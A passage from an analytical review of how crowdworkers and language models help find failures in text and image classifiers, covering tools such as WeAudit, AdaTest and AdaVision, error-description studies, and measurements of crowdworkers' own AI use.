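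Workers on Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, first chose the relation and then highlighted the words that led them to it. Three people worked on each sentence and were paid about $15 an hour. Smirnova and colleagues found the words that affected the model's answer by using programs such as LIME, which hides some of the words and records how the answer changes.

The table gives the overlap between the two sets of words as an F1 score, for sentences from a collection of news articles with 42 types of relation.

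| Model and method | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PA-LSTM, with LIME | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| SpanBERT, with LIME | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa, with LIME | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| PA-LSTM, with all the words between the two names | 0.78 | 0.57 |

Smirnova and colleagues see the lower overlap for wrong answers as a clear sign of wrong reasoning. But overlap also falls for wrong answers in the last row, which takes every word between the two names regardless of how the model uses them. So part of the fall must come from the sentences themselves, for example because more irrelevant words separate the names. Some mismatch is also inevitable, because workers highlight words for the relation they recognise, while LIME explains the one the model chose. Still, the overlap falls more than twice as much for PA-LSTM with LIME as in the last row, which suggests that the model's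 clues matter too.

The method can also reveal a weakness before it causes an error, whereas people write failure reports only after one. SpanBERT sometimes identified a cause of death correctly by relying on words that often accompany it, such as a date or a place. It might therefore fail on a sentence that has a date and a place but expresses a different relation.

Predicting errors on new sentences was harder because no worker had highlighted the relevant words in them. One approach flagged a prediction if the model's clues didn't resemble any that workers had marked for the same relation elsewhere. For SpanBERT, this caught 98% of the errors, but only 23% of the flagged predictions were wrong, compared with 31% for random flagging.

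These figures can't all describe the same set of predictions. If 31% of the predictions were wrong, catching 98% of those errors at 23% precision would require flagging more predictions than there were. In any case, catching nearly every error isn't impressive if it requires flagging nearly every prediction.

A decision tree did better using ordinary facts about the sentence and a count of the clues that matched words workers had marked. For SpanBERT, 51% of the predictions the tree flagged were wrong, and it flagged 43% of all the errors. Without the clues, the figures were 48% and 38%. The comparison with people's reasoning therefore helped somewhat, but most of the tree's success came from the other information.

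### Reports from the people who use a system

Crowdworkers who are given a set of known errors can't report problems that the developers haven't found, but a product's users can. Users may also notice things that a random worker would miss. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people with disabilities looked at AI-generated pictures of disabled people and noticed that the pictures mostly showed wheelchair users who looked sad and lonely.

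In 2021, Twitter invited the public to look for harmful biases in its image-cropping program, and OpenAI later ran a contest for feedback on ChatGPT. Deng and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners who were using crowdsourcing platforms for similar work, and watched 11 people try to find harmful biases in an image generator. All 11 had trouble putting their findings into words. One compared pictures of "rich people" and "poor people" and noticed that all the poor people were dressed alike, but wasn't sure how to explain why this was a problem.

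WeAudit is a website designed to help with this. Users can enter two descriptions, such as a politician giving a speech and a politician's secretary giving a speech, and compare the resulting pictures side by side. They can also look at worked examples and at a summary of the problems that others have reported. Those who find something harmful fill in a form with these questions:

- What did you observe?
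- Why could it be harmful, and to whom?
- What would the pictures look like if someone fixed the problem?

Answers to the last question, such as "the poor people would wear different kinds of clothes", are mainly meant to help the developer understand what the user objected to, rather than to provide a solution. Users can also mark the most relevant pictures and say whether the problem affects them personally.

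Comparing two descriptions resembles the editing check in Deblinder, since the user changes one detail and looks for a difference. But an image generator can produce different pictures from the same description. Suppose half of all the pictures show a woman, whichever description is used, and the user generates eight pictures from each. There is a 21% chance that the numbers of women will differ by at least three. A user who tries many pairs will soon find a striking difference that is due to chance, and won't recognize it as such without generating more pictures from the same pair.

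Other people then review each report, judging whether it is clear and whether they can understand why the writer considers the pictures harmful. They don't have to agree with the writer, because the practitioners worried that a vote would silence minorities. If 5% of reviewers belong to the group that a report concerns, there is an 86% chance that three randomly chosen reviewers will include none of its members. However, a reviewer can understand a report even if it describes a fluke, so these reviews don't replace a test of how often the problem occurs.

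In a three-week trial, 45 people used WeAudit to look for problems in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Ten industry practitioners then examined the results. Deng and colleagues report that the practitioners found the reports insightful and could imagine using WeAudit in their own work. These opinions are encouraging, but they don't show that the reports would lead to a better model.

Two other ideas from 2025 would make user reporting more systematic. The first, aggregated individual reporting, pools reports from many users of a system to find patterns. The base-rate formula applies here too, with a group's share of all users in place of P(feature). If a group makes up 10% of users but sends in 30% of the reports, its members report problems at three times the average rate. They may encounter three times as many problems, or they may be more willing to report them. The firm could find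 out which by testing the system on a sample of cases from each group.

Standardized flaw reports are easier to compare, because people otherwise describe the same fault in different ways and leave out different details. If a report records the exact input and model version, someone else can also try to reproduce the fault. One attempt may not be enough if the system's answers vary. A fault that occurs in 5% of answers has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten attempts.

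## Language models take over parts of the crowd's work, from 2022

People in these projects did up to four jobs. They proposed where a model might fail, produced cases, judged them and described what the failures had in common. Programs could already choose cases from a pool or group similar reports, but new sentences and explanations had to come from people. From 2022, researchers gave much of this work to large language models, though a person usually still judged the results.

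### AdaTest: GPT-3 writes and a person selects

In *Dynabench*, writers had to think of every sentence themselves. AdaTest leaves most of the writing to GPT-3. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, describe how it works, here for a model that labels statements as positive, negative or neutral:

1. The tester opens a topic, such as immigration, with a few statements and what to expect of the model, for instance that it shouldn't call them negative.
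2. GPT-3 gets about seven of these statements and writes many more like them, typically 25 to 150.
3. AdaTest runs the new statements through the model and lists the likeliest failures first.
4. The tester reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into subtopics.
5. The next round starts from the statements the tester kept, giving most weight to those that came closest to fooling the model or did fool it.

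One tester began with "This is not good", which the model assigned zero probability of being positive. As the tester accepted further suggestions, that probability rose to 0.28 for a sentence about pizza and 0.6 for one about escargot. It reached 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good", a wrong prediction confident enough to count as an unknown unknown even at a threshold of 0.9.

The process includes a tester because GPT-3 often gets the expected answer wrong. For example, it suggested "I'm tired of being silenced" as a statement that the model being tested shouldn't call negative, although most people would.

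Ribeiro and Lundberg first tried AdaTest with ten people who had a background in machine learning. In eight-minute sessions, the participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool in which testers write sentence templates. The count excluded invalid tests and near-duplicates.

In a second study, which is closer to crowdwork, 24 Americans with no technical background looked for acceptable political statements that a content-moderation model would classify as toxic. Half were progressive and half conservative. They spent five minutes on each topic with an improved version of the Dynabench interface, then ten minutes with AdaTest, and found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Since AdaTest always came second, some of this gain may come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for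 a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave AdaTest four times as productive.

Participants also wrote statements for the other political side. Six other people then judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements written for their own side. They accepted about twice as many of the statements from participants who shared their politics as of those from participants who didn't. So it still matters who does the testing, even when a language model writes most of the sentences.

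Failures per minute is a poor measure of variety, because a sentence about eggs and one about escargot can expose the same weakness. Some evidence on variety comes from a bilingual tester who looked for English sentences that a translation system would give the wrong gender in Portuguese. Working alone, the tester tried combinations of 15 subjects and 11 predicates, all about relatives and professions, and found four errors. With AdaTest, the tester found 32, covering 30 subjects and 27 predicates. But this was one person, in a 20-minute session split between the two methods.

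AdaTest also helps testers fix the failures they find. The tester retrains the model on the failures and then tests it again, because the first fix often overcorrects. After one model was retrained to stop classifying neutral statements about immigration as negative, it also classified "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. The tester can find and correct such mistakes in another round.

A team at a software company had already used GPT-3 without AdaTest to improve a model that recognises tasks in emails and meeting notes, raising its F1 score on one new test set from 0.51 to 0.66. One team member then spent about three hours repairing the model with AdaTest, and the score rose to 0.77. Both attempts used GPT-3, so the difference probably comes from the repeated testing and the person's choices.

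### AdaVision: searching five billion pictures

Finding new pictures had always been the main obstacle to open search for failures in image models. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, which uses a model called CLIP to search a collection of 5 billion pictures from the web. CLIP represents both pictures and text as lists of numbers that can be compared, so the list for the words "stop sign" is close to the lists for pictures of stop signs.

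The tester types in a topic and marks a few of the resulting pictures as passed, failed or off-topic. The next search returns pictures close to both the topic and the failures found so far, so if the model missed a stop sign partly covered in snow, more snowy signs will appear. A small classifier trained on the tester's marks moves likely failures to the top, and GPT-3 suggests new topics, such as unusual conditions that make a stop sign hard to see.

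Forty people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field tried AdaVision. They weren't crowdworkers, so the results may not carry over to a crowd. Each person had 15 to 20 minutes with the full version and as long with a plain CLIP search. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full version. Twelve of the 40 found at least two failure-prone topics with it, compared with one person using the plain search. One such topic was kitchen countertops, where a model tended to predict a microwave that wasn't there.

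Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with DOMINO, a fully automatic method that groups a model's errors and writes a caption for each group. Each method proposed five topics for each of six objects. The researchers then looked for new pictures that fitted each topic and checked how often two image classifiers failed on them.

| Source of the topics | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
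|---|---|---|
| Any picture of the object | 1% | 16% |
| DOMINO (two ways of writing captions) | 7% and 9% | 20% and 25% |
| AdaVision | 28% | 57% |

The table makes DOMINO look better by leaving out captions that named the wrong object or made no sense, such as "a photo of setup by banana". These were 62% of the captions from one version and 33% from the other. But the comparison also favours AdaVision, because its testers searched the same 5 billion pictures that later supplied the new test cases, while DOMINO could only group errors from a fixed test collection. One of the researchers also ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six objects. Since AdaVision is largely automatic, the result shows that keeping a person in the process is useful, but not how well people would do by themselves.

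Gao and colleagues used AdaVision's topics to repair ViT-H/14. Retraining it on 600 pictures from those topics raised its accuracy on new pictures of the same topics from 73% to 91%. Retraining it on 600 general pictures of the six objects raised that accuracy to only 83%. Accuracy on the standard test collection stayed at 88% in both cases.

### Do people draw the right conclusion from a group of errors?

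When a program finds the groups, a person can still describe them. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often such descriptions are right. They trained a network to detect everyday objects, then used DOMINO and a similar program, PlaneSpot, to find groups of pictures on which the network did badly. For comparison, they made groups of randomly chosen errors.

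Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 pictures. For each group, they described the kind of picture on which the network did worse, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the pictures that matched. The researchers then collected up to 40 pictures matching each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these pictures was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for the object in general. They found enough pictures to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

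| Pictures shown | Correct descriptions | Pictures that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot's groups | 49% | 12.8 |
| DOMINO's groups | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the descriptions were correct. Only the difference between DOMINO and random errors was too large to put down to chance.

Descriptions that fitted most of the pictures were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. For the two programs' groups, 60% of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the programs look for errors and can leave out similar pictures that the network got right, which is the same base-rate problem that failure reports have.

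Three students described each group. For the two programs' groups, all three gave the same description only 25% of the time, and they gave three different ones 30% of the time. A firm that asked only one person would often miss a plausible explanation that it could have tested.

The students did well with DOMINO's groups, but in Gao's experiment DOMINO's own captions led to hardly more errors than usual. People may write better descriptions than the captioning programs did. The two studies also used different networks, and Gao's ViT-H/14 made so few errors that DOMINO may have had little to group.

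### A language model describes the pattern

Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, compared people with a language model at describing errors and writing new examples. The "agent" in the title can be either. The method improves a text classifier in five steps:

1. Attack software alters words or letters in a text until the classifier makes a confident mistake (here, with a confidence of at least 0.65).
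2. The agent compares the original with the altered text and suggests a general cause, for example that the classifier can't handle less common words such as "dejected".
3. The agent also proposes a different weakness that might cause other mistakes.
4. For each hypothesis, the agent writes a new example and labels it.
5. The classifier trains again with these examples, which amount to 2% of the original training set.

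The agents were 168 people, recruited through Prolific at $12 an hour, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced. As a simpler alternative, Lippmann and colleagues corrected the labels of errors already found and added the corrected examples to the training data.

They tested two classifiers, BERT and Llama 2 7B, on texts altered by two kinds of attack. The table shows the average of the four results for each task, calculated from the error counts in the paper.

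| Task | Fall in confident errors, corrected labels | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 6% | 28% | 44% |
| Is a film review positive? | 8% | 24% | 19% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 10% | 19% | 3% |
| Average | 8% | 23% | 22% |

The average reduction in errors is almost the same for people and GPT-3.5, but one of the 12 tests, in which errors fell from 952 to 418, raises the human average considerably. Without that test, the average is 19% for people and 25% for GPT-3.5. Several participants misunderstood the question task, and in one test their examples increased errors by 5%.

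People occasionally noticed things that GPT-3.5 missed. One person recognised that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a reference to the Bible. But the human work cost $1,072, about 23 times the $46 for GPT-3.5, and took much longer.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether either agent's explanations were true. Automatic checks removed very short texts and those unlike the training data, but whoever wrote an example also labelled it. The main comparison also did not include a version in which GPT-3.5 wrote extra examples without a hypothesis, so some of the benefit might have come from more training data alone.

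A smaller experiment suggests that this could be a large part of it. Lippmann and colleagues planted gaps by removing film reviews that contained certain positive or negative words. They then wrote their own accurate descriptions of the gaps and had GPT-3.5 produce examples. Retraining cut confident errors by 74% to 81%, but it also cut them by 55% in a model with no planted gap.

The methods divide the four jobs as follows:

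| Method | Proposes where to look | Produces cases | Judges them | Describes the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaTest | Person and GPT-3 | GPT-3 | Person | Person, with suggestions from GPT-3 |
| AdaVision | Person and GPT-3 | Image search | Person, helped by a small classifier | Person, with suggestions from GPT-3 |
| DOMINO with captions | Grouping program | Existing collection | Existing labels | Captioning program |
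| Agent in the loop, with GPT-3.5 | Attack software, then GPT-3.5 | Attack software, then GPT-3.5 | Existing labels, then GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |

### Few direct comparisons with people

Lippmann and colleagues measured how much retraining helped, but not how many different weaknesses each agent identified or how many of its hypotheses were right. Few if any studies from 2025 or 2026 appear to give crowdworkers and an automated method the same classifier and compare the number, variety and validity of the failures they find.

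The closest recent work is research on attacking AI systems, which grew out of the crowd testing of chat models for harmful output. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares manual and automated attempts at the same challenges. Automated attempts succeeded more often on most challenges, especially those that called for systematic exploration. Manual attempts sometimes did better on challenges that needed creative reasoning. If participants chose whether to automate, some of the difference could be due to the skill of those who did.

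*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two reasons to be careful with such comparisons. Open competitions attract many beginners, so the average human success rate can understate what skilled people would achieve. Automated methods also make far more attempts, so counting attempts per success makes them look inefficient even when they are faster. The cost per distinct verified error would be a fairer way to compare methods of finding a classifier's errors.

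### Crowdworkers who use language models

Comparing people with language models also assumes that the people did the work themselves. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) examined AI use on Mechanical Turk in a small Swiss study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 workers $1 per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers, and analysed 46 of the summaries. They trained a classifier to distinguish summaries written by ChatGPT from ones people had written before ChatGPT existed.

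The classifier attributed 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) to a language model at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. With so few summaries, the higher figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Keystroke records gave the classifier some support, since it labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. But the researchers deliberately chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about crowdwork in general.

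AI use also depends heavily on the platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged people who admitted using AI or who repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The method can miss AI use or mistake ordinary pasting for it, but these errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

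Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but it remained at 27.5% or more, and 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, no AI use was detected among 50 participants who were asked not to use it, compared with four participants when no such request was made. A difference that small could be due to chance.

The newest estimate is much lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 tasks they submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

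This low rate is compatible with the higher estimates, which count the people using AI in a single writing task. Sehgal and colleagues included every kind of study, and most workers rarely used ChatGPT in them. The estimate may miss some AI use, since about three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. But all 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, so the estimate may be too high for Prolific as a whole. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, so the rate for writing failure reports may well be above 1%.

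Requesters approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions had clearly prohibited AI and the records showed a payment decision. Many requesters may not have noticed the AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-generated answers. These researchers mostly recognised the answers by their style, which is an unreliable guide.

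If a worker uses a language model to write a sentence that fools a classifier, and other people confirm the error, the failure is still real. Using a language model to confirm the error is a bigger problem, because that model may make the same mistake as the model under test.

When crowdworkers use a language model to write explanations, the firm may get variations on one model's ideas instead of the many people's ideas it paid for. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI answers to an open question typically covered four themes each, compared with one for the other answers, but they were more similar to one another.
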